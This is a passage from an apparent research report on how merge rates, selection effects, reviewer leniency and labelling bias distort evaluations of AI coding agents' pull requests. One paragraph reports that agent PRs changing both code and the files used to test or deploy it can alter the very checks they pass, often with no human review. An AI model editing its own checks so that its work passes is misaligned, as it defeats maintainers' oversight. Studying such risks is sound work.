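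Codex's merge rate is 17 points higher than Devin's, and workflow causes account for 16 of those points. Devin has slightly fewer clear failures, but the samples are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The unexplained rejections could tip the balance either way. Let $r$ be an agent's rejection rate, $k$ the share of its rejections that are clear failures, $u$ the share without a visible reason, and $\lambda$ the unknown fraction of those that were really failures. The overall rate of rejected failures is then

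$$F = r(k + \lambda u).$$

As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the failure rate $F$ rises from 11% to 25% for Devin and from 14% to 24% for Codex. If $\lambda$ is the same for both, Devin has the lower failure rate when $\lambda$ is below about two thirds, and Codex has the lower one above that. But $\lambda$ may differ between the two agents, and the calculation still counts every merge as a success.

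So the conclusion holds up well for these two agents, but the samples for the others are too small to support firm conclusions. Claude Code had only 8 rejections, 1 of them a clear failure, which is compatible with a true share of clear failures anywhere from about 2% to 47%. Cursor had 22 rejections, 15 of them clear failures, so its merge rate may be a better guide to performance than Devin's. The researchers read the PRs but did not run the code, so the study had no independent measure of quality. It shows that outcomes reflect workflow as well as performance, but not how much a ranking by merge rate would differ from a ranking by quality.

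### Finer outcome categories

An evaluator can replace the two outcomes with a longer list, using what people and machines left on each PR. The following scheme combines distinctions from the studies above:

| Outcome | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Merged as submitted, after review | Approval or comments from someone other than the submitter, and no later commits |
| Merged after the agent revised it | A reviewer's request, followed only by the agent's commits |
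| Merged after someone else changed it | Commits by a reviewer or the user |
| Merged with no visible review | No response from anyone but the submitter |
| Closed for a fault | Failed checks caused by the change, or a reviewer's explanation |
| Closed as unwanted or replaced | A maintainer's comment or a link to other work |
| Closed for inactivity | A closing message from the agent or a bot |
| Closed because the agent broke down | An error message or no commits |
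| Closed as an experiment | A title or comment that describes it as a test |
| Closed with no visible reason | None of the above |
| Still open | No decision yet |

Some PRs fit more than one row. A change may fail its tests and then be rejected in favor of another PR, so the evaluator must decide in advance which row takes priority. Even with a written scheme, coders often disagree. Abujadallah and colleagues had to settle 93 conflicts among their 306 cases. Ehsani and colleagues reported a kappa of only 0.55 after the first 50 PRs, which rose to 0.91 over the first 100 once the coders had discussed their disagreements and revised the categories.

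Review discussions can also show how much effort a merge took. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Two agents with the same merge rate could take up different amounts of maintainers' time.

Some rejections remain unexplained even after closer reading. Nakashima and colleagues propose simple rules for finding them, such as flagging PRs that their own author closed within seven days, but even their best rule had an average F1 score of 69%, so it makes many mistakes. Dropping these PRs makes sense in a study of the reasons reviewers give. When estimating how often an agent fails, it would be safer to keep them and report a range, because dropping them assumes that the unexplained rejections resemble the explained ones.

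## Which work reaches the record and which does not

All these outcomes concern pull requests that somebody opened in a project willing to receive them. Before that, someone chose a task for the agent, looked at the result and decided to submit it. Both choices keep some work out of the record. They depend on how hard the task was or how well the agent did it, so the recorded work isn't a fair sample of what the agent does.

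### The tasks people give to agents

Much of what agents do never leads to a pull request. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for new code. Merge rates don't measure how well an agent explains code. In a quarter of the sessions, the developer wrote all the code that was eventually committed.

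Among tasks that produce PRs, the merge rate depends heavily on the type of task, as Ehsani and colleagues' figures showed. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 closed PRs from AIDev, which uses a language model to sort PRs by task. Projects merged 84.0% of PRs for routine chores, the highest rate, and 82.1% of documentation PRs. They merged 66.1% of PRs that added features and 55.4% of those for performance work, the lowest rate among the common types.

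Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor because this 29-point spread exceeds the differences between agents on most types of task. Bug fixes are an exception, since projects merged 83.0% of Codex's but only 45.6% of Devin's, a difference of 37 points. Task type therefore can't explain every difference between agents.

It can still distort an overall comparison, because people give different agents different work. New features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's PRs in this sample and 29.2% of Copilot's, while bug fixes made up 22.3% and 41.6%. In an extreme case, the mix of tasks can put two agents in the wrong order:

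| | Documentation merged | Features merged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 68 of 80 (85%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 80% |
| Agent B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 70% |

Agent B does better on both types of task, yet its overall rate is 10 points lower because most of its tasks are the harder type. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The usual remedy is standardisation, which asks what each agent's rate would be if both had the same mix of tasks. If $m_{a,t}$ is agent $a$'s merge rate on task type $t$, and $w_t$ is the share of that type in the common mix, the standardised rate is

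$$m_a^{\text{std}} = \sum_t w_t\, m_{a,t}.$$

Together the two agents have 100 documentation tasks and 100 features, so an even mix is a natural choice. With that mix, Agent A's rate is $0.5 \times 85 + 0.5 \times 60 = 72.5\%$ and Agent B's is $0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 65 = 77.5\%$. Agent B would lead by 5 points under any mix, because it leads by 5 on each type. When each agent is better at a different type of task, the mix can decide the ranking, so an analyst should also report the separate rates. In Pinna and colleagues' data, for example, Codex was far ahead of Devin on fixes but slightly behind on tests, though the difference on tests could be due to chance.

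Standardisation only corrects for what the analyst has recorded. "Feature" covers anything from a new button to a new storage system, and nobody labels the difficulty. Suppose projects merged 4 of Agent A's 5 easy features and 8 of its 15 hard ones, and 45 of Agent B's 60 easy features and 7 of its 20 hard ones. The totals are the same as in the table, but Agent A is better at both easy features (80% against 75%) and hard ones (53% against 35%). An analyst who standardised by task type would wrongly rank Agent B higher on features (65% against 60%) and have no way to notice.

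Users probably sort tasks by difficulty, as Toub's colleagues did when they gave Copilot the more narrowly bounded ones. A vendor could do the same to improve its figures.

The mix of tasks also changes over time. Devin's merge rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while the share of its work devoted to features grew by almost 10 percentage points. Pinna and colleagues suggest that the trend may therefore understate Devin's improvement. That is plausible if later features were as hard as earlier ones, but users might equally have learned what Devin could do and started giving it easier features.

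### What users discard before submitting

*SWE-chat* also gives some idea of how much agent work users throw away. Its sessions come from developers who installed Entire, a tool that logs sessions and links them to commits. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit. Developers deleted about 30%, and the agents themselves rewrote most of the rest.

In sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived. Baumann and colleagues note that the output may have been better or may have received less scrutiny. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a lower overall survival rate, 44%, from an earlier analysis of 6,000 sessions. Newer models, new participants or changes in method could all have contributed to the increase since then.

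Sessions that users abandoned are harder to count, since the logs are tied to commits. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if abandoned sessions missing from the record made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the true average would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2. The developers had also agreed to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

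A simple model shows what discarding does to a merge rate. Let $p$ be the share of an agent's results that are good, and suppose its user submits a share $s_1$ of the good results and $s_0$ of the bad ones. The share of *submitted* work that is good is then

$$q = \frac{p\,s_1}{p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0}.$$

If an agent gets half its tasks right, a user who submits everything has $q = 50\%$, where $q$ is the share of submitted results that are good. A more careful user, who submits 90% of the good results and 30% of the bad, has $q = 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75\%$. If reviewers accept 90% of good work and 30% of bad, the merge rates are 60% for the first user and 75% for the second, although both use the same agent. A user who reruns the agent until something works and submits only that would have an even higher rate, and the failed runs would not appear in the public record.

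Whether this is an error depends on the decision being made. A maintainer deals only with submitted work, so $q$ is the right quantity for deciding how closely to review it. A company choosing an agent will also pay for the attempts its developers discard, so it needs to know $p$, which public records can't provide.

### Projects that limit or refuse outside work

Throughout 2026, GitHub gave maintainers more ways to keep submitted work out of their projects, because the volume of pull requests had become hard to manage.

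In February, GitHub began letting projects restrict PRs to collaborators or disable them entirely (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Disabling PRs also hides the existing ones, so researchers can lose access to years of decisions. This is the selective survival that Webb and colleagues described. In June, GitHub let projects cap how many PRs a user without write access can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). In August, it added a setting that can apply the cap to all of an organisation's projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

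A cap on open PRs can affect the merge rate as well as the number of PRs. A user who reaches the cap has to merge or close one PR before opening another, and may close a promising one that reviewers have been slow to read. In a merge-rate study, that would count as a rejection. Users may also hold back their weaker work, which would raise the rate. Draft PRs don't count towards the cap, so some work may stay in draft for longer.

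Maintainers can exempt contributors they trust from pull request limits. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes plans to automate these exemptions, for instance for anyone who has already had a PR merged in the project. Past acceptance would then influence whose later work gets into the record.

Some projects refuse outside pull requests (PRs). *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes Flue, a framework for building agents, whose project automatically closes every outside PR and turns it into an issue or a discussion. If the maintainers like the idea, they may have their own agents implement it, but the original PR stays closed and unmerged. An analyst who didn't know about the policy would conclude that Flue's maintainers had rejected everything they received.

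The agent work that such projects do merge comes from a different population. Vercel, a web-hosting company, built agents to handle issues and PRs for its AI SDK, a toolkit for developers. Vercel says that within four weeks these agents were writing 25% to 35% of the project's merged PRs. An engineer there said the team trusts its own agents because it has tuned their prompts and knows which kinds of bug they fix well. A high merge rate for these agents would therefore not show how well the same model performs for someone outside the team.

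When projects leave the record, the average merge rate can change even if nothing else does. Suppose two projects each receive 100 PRs from agents, and the first merges 30% of them while the second merges 80%. The combined rate is 55%. If the first project stops accepting outside PRs, the rate rises to 80%, and the agents appear to have improved. The strictest projects may be among the most likely to close, since they spend the most effort on work they reject. Trends are therefore safer to study using only projects that stayed open under the same rules for the whole period.

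### How curl's security reports changed

Many such changes can accumulate in one year, as they did at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Outsiders report suspected vulnerabilities to its maintainers, who confirm or dismiss each report in a review decision much like a merge. Until the end of January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty that paid for reports of genuine vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, closed it after a flood of worthless AI-written reports.

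Stenberg announced the later changes in *curl security moves again* (2026), *curl summer of bliss* (2026) and *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). HackerOne, which appears in the table below, is a website that handles vulnerability reports for many organisations.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on a count of HackerOne reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The bounty ended and reporting moved to GitHub | The series stops |
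| 1 March | Reporting returned to HackerOne, still without payment | The series resumes with unpaid reporters |
| 1 July to 3 August | The project accepted no reports | A gap of a month |
| 26 October | Reports of low or medium severity moved to public GitHub issues | Most reports disappear |

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and that the share the project confirmed had recovered to around 15% or 16%, the level of 2024. AI tools may have become much better at finding vulnerabilities. But the reward had also ended just before the improvement, so people who had sent in anything that might earn money no longer had a reason to. We can't separate these two explanations using curl's record alone.

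Evidence from other projects favours better tools as the explanation. In etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg credits the tools most, because HackerOne had changed little and many projects that don't use it saw the same shift. More than two dozen other projects confirmed the trend in a poll he calls unscientific, and they are unlikely to have all stopped paying for reports at the same time. The end of the bounty may have contributed at curl, but how much is unknown.

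The October change is a bigger problem for anyone counting submissions. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so the number on HackerOne should fall by about 90% even if people find as many flaws as before. If someone files a less severe vulnerability there, the maintainers close the report as "informative" and ask the reporter to resubmit it on GitHub. A correct report can then look unsuccessful on HackerOne and appear a second time on GitHub.

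Reports from the two sites are hard to combine. In the newsletter *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, Stenberg said that counting reports had become harder since the move. That week's reports included a batch of 25 low-severity findings from a single Anthropic project. *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026 listed eight reports for the week, none of them confirmed. This doesn't necessarily mean that quality declined, because if 15.5% of reports are genuine, a group of eight will contain none about a quarter of the time.

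A human baseline is no longer available here either. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that curl received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent.

After a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests to the project, *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 announced a limit of two open pull requests per contributor, whether or not they used AI.

### Submissions that nobody judges

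Even in a project that welcomes agents' work, a PR may close without anyone but its creator having looked at it, so some studies leave such PRs out. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed PRs that had at least one review or comment from someone other than the creator and came from projects with certain open-source licences. That left 7,156 of AIDev's 33,596 PRs, or 21%. The next table compares the merge rates of these PRs with the rates for all closed PRs in the same dataset, calculated from Nakashima and colleagues' counts.

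| Agent | All closed PRs | Closed PRs with outside comment or review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 85.8% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 55.0% | 68.0% |

Codex's lead over Copilot shrinks from 31 points to 10. The licence rule may account for part of this, but the most likely reason is that the filter removed many Codex PRs that users had merged themselves without comment, and many Copilot PRs that someone had closed without comment.

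The filtered rates come closer to measuring what reviewers thought. But maintainers often reject bad work without comment, so the filter can also remove some of an agent's worst PRs. The table shows both sets of rates so that readers can at least see the filter's effect.

Other filters have equally large effects. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) selected 12,256 PRs from AIDev that changed Java files and found that projects had merged 86.9% of them, but 94.3% of those PRs came from Codex.

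### Outcomes that exist only for accepted work

Among PRs that somebody did judge, maintainers can revert only those they merged, so a study of reverts has the selective labels problem described at the start of this report.

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the selective labels problem in 2017, and Kleinberg and colleagues examined it further in a 2018 study of bail decisions. A judge releases some defendants before trial and detains others, and only those released have a chance to miss their court date or commit another offence. Anyone testing whether an algorithm would decide better than the judge therefore lacks outcomes for the detained defendants. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives lending and hiring as further examples. Medicine has an older version of the problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces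 to work from 1983 on verification bias. Doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they send for a definitive test, so researchers who study only those patients can misjudge the accuracy of a cheaper test.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write the problem compactly. Applied to pull requests, let $Y^*_i = 1$ if maintainers would revert PR $i$ after merging it, and let $D_i = 1$ if they do merge it. The analyst sees only

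$$Y_i = D_i\,Y^*_i.$$

For a rejected PR this product is zero whatever the value of $Y^*_i$, so the zero means "unknown" and not "no revert".

Suppose an agent submits 100 PRs, and maintainers merge 60 and later revert 6 of those. What would the revert rate have been if they had merged all 100? Let $\lambda$ be the unknown share of the 40 rejected PRs that they would have reverted. Then

$$P(Y^*=1) = \frac{6 + 40\lambda}{100}.$$

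If all the rejected PRs were harmless, $\lambda = 0$ and the rate is 6%. If all were faulty, $\lambda = 1$ and the rate is 46%. Every value in between is equally consistent with the record, and collecting more PRs of the same kind won't narrow the range. Its width, 40 points, equals the rejection rate, so the range would be narrower if fewer PRs were rejected.

A maintainer who plans to keep reviewing the agent's pull requests can use the revert rate among those merged, which is 6 in 60, or 10%. A team considering letting the agent merge its own work needs the rate for all 100 pull requests, because nobody would then filter out the other 40.

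To narrow the range, an analyst has to assume something about the rejected PRs:

| Assumption about the 40 rejected PRs | Revert rate if maintainers had merged all 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 46% |
| At least as fault-prone as the merged ones | 10% to 46% |
| One to three times as fault-prone | 10% to 18% |
| As fault-prone as merged ones of the same size | 15.6%, in the example below |

It is usually reasonable to assume that rejected work is at least as fault-prone as merged work, because reviewers try to keep faults out. The assumption could fail in a project that rejects PRs mainly as duplicates or for lack of time. It raises only the lower end of the range.

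An upper limit on $\lambda$ narrows the range more, but someone has to justify it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) builds its method on such limits, using 0 and 1 when nothing is known. The paper also shows that if a lender repeatedly retrains a loan-approval model only on accepted applicants, ignoring the missing cases, the model can end up arbitrarily far from the right one.

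The last row of the table assumes that outcomes are "missing at random", which means that among PRs with the same recorded features, the rejected ones would have fared as well as the merged ones. Despite the name, it doesn't mean that reviewers reject PRs at random. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes this assumption as the link between selective labels and the general theory of missing data.

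For example, suppose that 60 of the 100 PRs are small and 40 are large. Maintainers merge 50 small ones and revert 3 (6%), and they merge 10 large ones and also revert 3 (30%). Applying these rates to all the PRs gives $60 \times 0.06 + 40 \times 0.30 = 15.6$ reverts. Weighting each merged large PR as four submissions and each merged small one as 1.2 gives the same result.

This only works if the maintainers merged some PRs of every kind, a condition known as overlap. If they had rejected every large PR, the analyst would have no revert rate to apply to large ones. With only 10 merged large PRs, one more or one fewer revert would change the estimate by 4 points.

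The deeper difficulty is that reviewers know more than the analyst. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees information missing from the recorded data. Similarly, a code reviewer has read the change, while the analyst may have only its size, its type and the agent's name. If reviewers reject large PRs that look wrong and merge large ones that look right, 15.6% is too low. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) develops a general method for bounding the error that an unrecorded factor could cause in such cases. In the simple case here, if rejected PRs are $k$ times as fault-prone as merged ones, the overall fault rate is $6 + 4k$ percent, so a reader can calculate it for any assumed value of $k$.

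Sometimes two agents can be compared without any of these assumptions. If maintainers merge 95 of one agent's 100 PRs and revert 1, then between 1% and 6% of its PRs would have been reverted had all 100 been merged. If they merge 60 of another agent's 100 PRs and revert 12, the range is 12% to 52%. The ranges don't overlap, so the first agent would have had fewer reverts regardless of the quality of the rejected PRs. Such cases will be rare for agents with high rejection rates, because the range is as wide as the share of PRs rejected. Among the human-reviewed PRs that Peralta and colleagues counted, it would be 29 points wide for Codex and 46 for Devin.

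Unlike in bail and medicine, rejected work in software often still exists, so researchers can test it. *Merged, Not Measured* ran 23 rejected patches. By contrast, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) relies on experts' opinions of what would have happened to patients after cardiac arrest, because doctors' judgements about the chance of recovery affect whose recovery anyone can observe. Testing a random sample of an agent's rejected PRs would give a direct estimate of how many contain faults. This would not quite estimate $\lambda$, since maintainers don't notice every fault and sometimes revert sound code. Where testing is impractical, differences between reviewers can supply some of the missing outcomes, because a lenient reviewer merges work that a strict one would have refused.

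## Reviewer strictness and bias

Two maintainers can disagree about whether to merge the same pull request. When METR asked maintainers to judge old patches again, they rejected some human-written ones that projects had merged. If analysts can measure how strict each reviewer is, they can adjust for it when comparing agents, and can sometimes estimate how work that strict reviewers rejected would have turned out.

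### Measuring leniency

A reviewer's leniency is their tendency to accept work that other reviewers would refuse. The simplest estimate is the share of PRs they merge. To study one particular PR, the analyst leaves it out and uses only the reviewer's other cases. If the reviewer handled $n$ PRs, the estimate for PR $i$ is

$$\hat{\ell}_{-i} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} D_j,$$

where $D_j$ is 1 if the reviewer merged PR $j$ and 0 if they refused it. For a reviewer who merged 8 PRs out of 10, the estimate is 7 out of 9 (78%) for each PR they merged and 8 out of 9 (89%) for each one they refused.

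Leaving the PR out of its reviewer's merge rate matters because an excellent PR usually gets merged, which raises that rate. The rate then partly reflects the PR's own quality, when it should measure only the reviewer. This effect is negligible with thousands of cases per reviewer, but not with ten. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) shows that it brings back part of the selection bias that the method should remove.

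A reviewer's leniency also has to be measured relative to others who review similar work. A maintainer who merges 90% of documentation PRs may be no more lenient than one who merges 60% of changes to a database. In their main example, on patents, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compare each examiner only with others in the same specialist unit at about the same time, because any of them could have received the application. In software, the equivalent group would be people who review the same part of the same project in the same period.

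Even a simple adjustment for reviewer strictness can change a comparison between agents. Suppose reviewers merged 70% of one agent's PRs and 60% of another's. The first agent's reviewers merged 75% of the other PRs they handled, while the second agent's reviewers merged only 50%. The first agent's merge rate is 5 percentage points below its reviewers' usual rate, and the second's is 10 points above. This assumes that the reviewers' other PRs are of similar quality, which an analyst would need to check.

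### The leniency design

A leniency design goes further and uses near-random assignment of cases to measure the effects of reviewers' decisions. In the patent example, the aim is to learn whether a patent makes a young firm more inventive. Firms that receive patents do file more of them later, but they may have been stronger to begin with. If a coin toss sends each application to a lenient or a strict examiner, the two groups of firms start out alike, so any later difference must come from the lenient examiner's extra grants.

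*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) applies this idea to selective labels. In the bail example, a more lenient judge might have released a defendant whom another judge detained, and there would then be an outcome to record. Similarly, a more lenient reviewer might have accepted a PR that another reviewer refused.

Suppose a project assigns PRs at random to two reviewers until each has had 100:

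| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Merged and later needed fixing | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Fault rate among merged PRs | 10% | 17.5% | |

Because the two batches are comparable, the strict reviewer would have merged about 50 of the lenient reviewer's PRs, and about 5 of those would have needed fixing. The lenient reviewer merged 30 more, and these account for the other 9 faults. Their fault rate is

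$$\frac{0.14 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.50} = 30\%.$$

That is three times the rate among the PRs the strict reviewer merged. An analyst who assumed that refused PRs were like merged ones would have underestimated it.

The 30% fault rate applies only to the 30 PRs that the lenient reviewer would merge and the strict one would not. It is unknown how many of the 20 PRs that even the lenient reviewer refused would have caused faults. With only the strict reviewer's cases, the possible total from merging all 100 PRs ranges from 5 to 55 faults. Adding the lenient reviewer's cases narrows the range to between 14 and 34. If the 20 refused PRs are at least as fault-prone as the 30, the minimum rises to 20 faults.

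Chen and colleagues also derive a condition under which the same 30% would hold for all the PRs. Roughly, a PR's likelihood of being faulty must be unrelated to how much its review outcome depends on the choice of reviewer. For the 30% to hold in the example, 16 of the 20 remaining PRs would have to be faulty, which is possible, but nothing in the record supports it. Chen and colleagues consider such conditions too strong and develop ranges for cases where the conditions fail.

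Chance is also a serious problem. With only 100 cases per reviewer, a 95% confidence interval around the 30% figure runs from about 3% to 57%, so a real study would need far more cases.

### Why code review strains the design

The calculation depends on four conditions. The easiest to check is relevance, meaning that the reviewers differ in leniency. If one merged 62% and the other 60%, the analyst would be dividing by 2 percentage points, and one more or one fewer fault by chance would change the answer greatly.

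Random assignment of reviewers is much harder to find. In most projects, reviewers choose what to review, or colleagues ask them because they know that part of the code. A careful maintainer who takes on the riskiest changes may merge fewer PRs than a colleague and still see more of them fail. An analyst would then wrongly conclude that strictness causes faults. A team that rotates its reviewers comes closer to random assignment.

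The exclusion condition requires that reviewers affect the later outcome only by accepting or refusing. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues find this reasonable for patents unless examiners also do other things, such as advise the firms. Code reviewers routinely give advice, and strict ones probably give more.

Suppose the strict reviewer's requests for changes prevented 3 faults among the 50 PRs they merged. Without those requests, the same 50 PRs would have had 8 faults. Then 8 of the lenient reviewer's 14 faults would come from PRs that both reviewers would merge, and only 6 from the extra 30. The true rate for the extra merges would be 20%, and the design would overstate it by half.

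Monotonicity means that the lenient reviewer would merge everything the strict one would. It fails when reviewers care about different things, for example if one insists on tests and the other on speed. If the lenient reviewer refused 10 of the 50 PRs that the strict one merges and merged 40 others, the 9 extra faults would be a net figure, and the fault rate among those 40 could be anywhere from 22.5% to 35%.

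None of the studies of agents' PRs described so far used a leniency design, and there may be no such study. A company that rotates its reviewers would be well placed to try one. It would also need to keep the first version of each PR to test how many faults the reviewers' requests had removed.

### Merges without a reviewer

A reviewer's leniency can be measured only on PRs that someone reviewed. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, looked for signs of review on PRs that people and agents opened in June and July 2025 and that were merged by the end of August. They examined 2,232 PRs from external contributors, who cannot merge their own work. Someone other than the author had reviewed 82.7% of the human PRs and 63.6% of the agents' PRs.

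After adjusting for size, tests and the popularity of the project, the study found that an agent's identity cut the odds of human review by 63.7%. This figure sounds larger than the 19-point gap between the review rates, 82.7% and 63.6%, because it measures odds. Those rates correspond to odds of about 4.8 to 1 and 1.7 to 1, a fall of nearly two thirds.

The researchers were especially concerned about PRs that change both an application and the files used to test, build or deploy it. Such a PR can alter the checks that it then passes. In two datasets, 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' merged PRs of this type had no comment or review from anyone but the author. The median wait before merging was about 26 minutes for these unreviewed PRs in the first dataset and 31 minutes in the second, compared with 50 hours and 16 hours for PRs that maintainers reviewed.

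The gap in review rates may be misleading. A maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything, and the study would count that as no review. Some of the agents counted as external may also have been started by the project's own maintainers. Copilot and Devin produced over half of the agent PRs in the dataset behind the comparison, and they open PRs from bot accounts, which might have looked external even when a maintainer started the agent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found a gap of only 4 points in its own sample. Since the study covers only merged PRs, it also can't show how often maintainers rejected agents' work without reviewing it.

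When nobody looks at a PR before merging it, good and bad work get through at the same rate. In the earlier notation, $a = b$, so the formula for recovering quality, $q = (m-b)/(a-b)$, divides by zero. More data of the same kind won't fix this. An analyst should therefore report reviewed and unreviewed merges separately, and shouldn't treat the unreviewed ones as anyone's judgement of the agent.

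### Experiments on AI labels

Reviewers may judge an agent's work differently if they know an agent produced it. Merge rates alone can't show whether they do, because agents and people submit different work. Experimenters avoid this problem by showing reviewers identical code with different authorship labels.

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, ran such an experiment before today's coding agents existed. Computer science students lay in a brain scanner and had 25 seconds to accept or reject each of 60 small PRs. Each PR came with a picture of a man, a woman or a computer, with the computer representing an automated repair tool. The students accepted 84.4% of the PRs shown with a woman, 79.7% of those shown with a man and 78.0% of those shown with a computer.

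The paper reports this as a bias against machines. The three rates differ by more than chance would easily explain, but most of that difference comes from the high rate for women. The gap between the machine and the man is under 2 points, which could well be chance.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, found a larger penalty in an experiment with 1,026 engineers. They showed the engineers Python code that another engineer had supposedly written, either with or without AI. The code was always the same, but reviewers who believed that the engineer had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. The experiment was part of a wider study of a technology company where few engineers used the company's AI coding assistant, although it was already on their computers (Çıtak, 2025, *Fear of judgment deters women from AI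 tools*).

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, looked for the same penalty at Microsoft and didn't find it. In October and November 2025, 447 of the company's software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Each piece had a fictional author with either the most junior title, Level 1 Engineer, or the senior title of Principal Engineer. The accompanying message ended by stating whether the author had used AI to help generate the code. The researchers randomly paired the pieces of code with authors and messages.

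The engineers rated the code's quality, readability and security, and the author's skill. Butler and colleagues combined these answers into scores and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings normally vary:

| Label | Effect on rating of the author's competence | Effect on rating of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Author used AI | −0.03 (no detectable effect) | No detectable effect |
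| Author was senior | +0.18 | +0.15 |

In the Microsoft study, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI on competence ran from −0.13 to +0.06. On the same scale, the penalty that Acar and colleagues found would be about −0.28. The study therefore rules out a penalty of that size among these engineers, but not a small one. Seniority had a clear effect on ratings of identical code, though it didn't change how many comments reviewers left or whether they would recommend the author for a job.

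The main weakness is that Butler and colleagues didn't check whether each participant had noticed the sentence about AI. Some clearly had, since 28 of 238 written responses about AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 about the other code. If many others overlooked it, the study would underestimate any bias. The researchers also didn't register their analysis in advance.

### Why the experiments disagree

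The reviewers' own use of AI probably explains much of the difference. According to Butler and colleagues, the competence penalty in the earlier experiment came almost entirely from engineers who hadn't adopted AI. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among non-adopters and 0.02 among adopters, who were only 41% of the population. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code. Weighting the two earlier penalties by each group's share gives about 0.28, close to the overall penalty of 0.31, so the penalty should be very small in a population almost entirely of adopters. This fits the Microsoft result well, although early adopters may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

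The effect of a label may also depend on what it describes. The Microsoft message named a person who had used AI as a tool and remained responsible for the code. Huang and colleagues presented the machine as the only author, which is closer to the case of an agent opening its own PR. The Microsoft result therefore doesn't rule out a penalty for agents.

There is some evidence against reviewer bias based on whether a person or AI wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did, with developers accepting more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

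That experiment and the one by Huang and colleagues measured acceptance, while the two workplace experiments measured opinions of the code and its author. A reviewer can think less of an author and still merge the work, so a competence penalty doesn't necessarily lower the merge rate. Overall, a large penalty seems unlikely among professionals who use AI themselves. But none of these experiments recreates the position of a volunteer maintainer with a long queue of agents' PRs, and many of the public records come from maintainers in that position.

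A label can also change how people review without changing their verdict. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python code. The code was all written by people, but the experimenters labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, didn't change. The study didn't measure whether the extra time helped participants find the faults planted in the code. If it does, reviewers could reject more AI-labelled work simply because they find more of its faults.

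### What reviewers report about themselves

Surveys suggest a much stronger reaction to AI than the experiments do. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about PRs by people and PRs generated mainly by AI:

| Answer | Human PRs | AI PRs |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust that the code is correct | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Own reasoning through critical cases is what most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
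| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

In addition, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI PRs. If they act as they say, an agent's PR would have to be better than a person's to get merged.

These are stated attitudes, and people don't always know or report how they behave. Questions that compare human and AI work may also lead respondents to report a difference, although the survey let them answer that there was none. The finding that agents' merged PRs get less review seems to conflict with the survey answers. Both could be true if maintainers are demanding when they review an agent's work but often merge it without a review.

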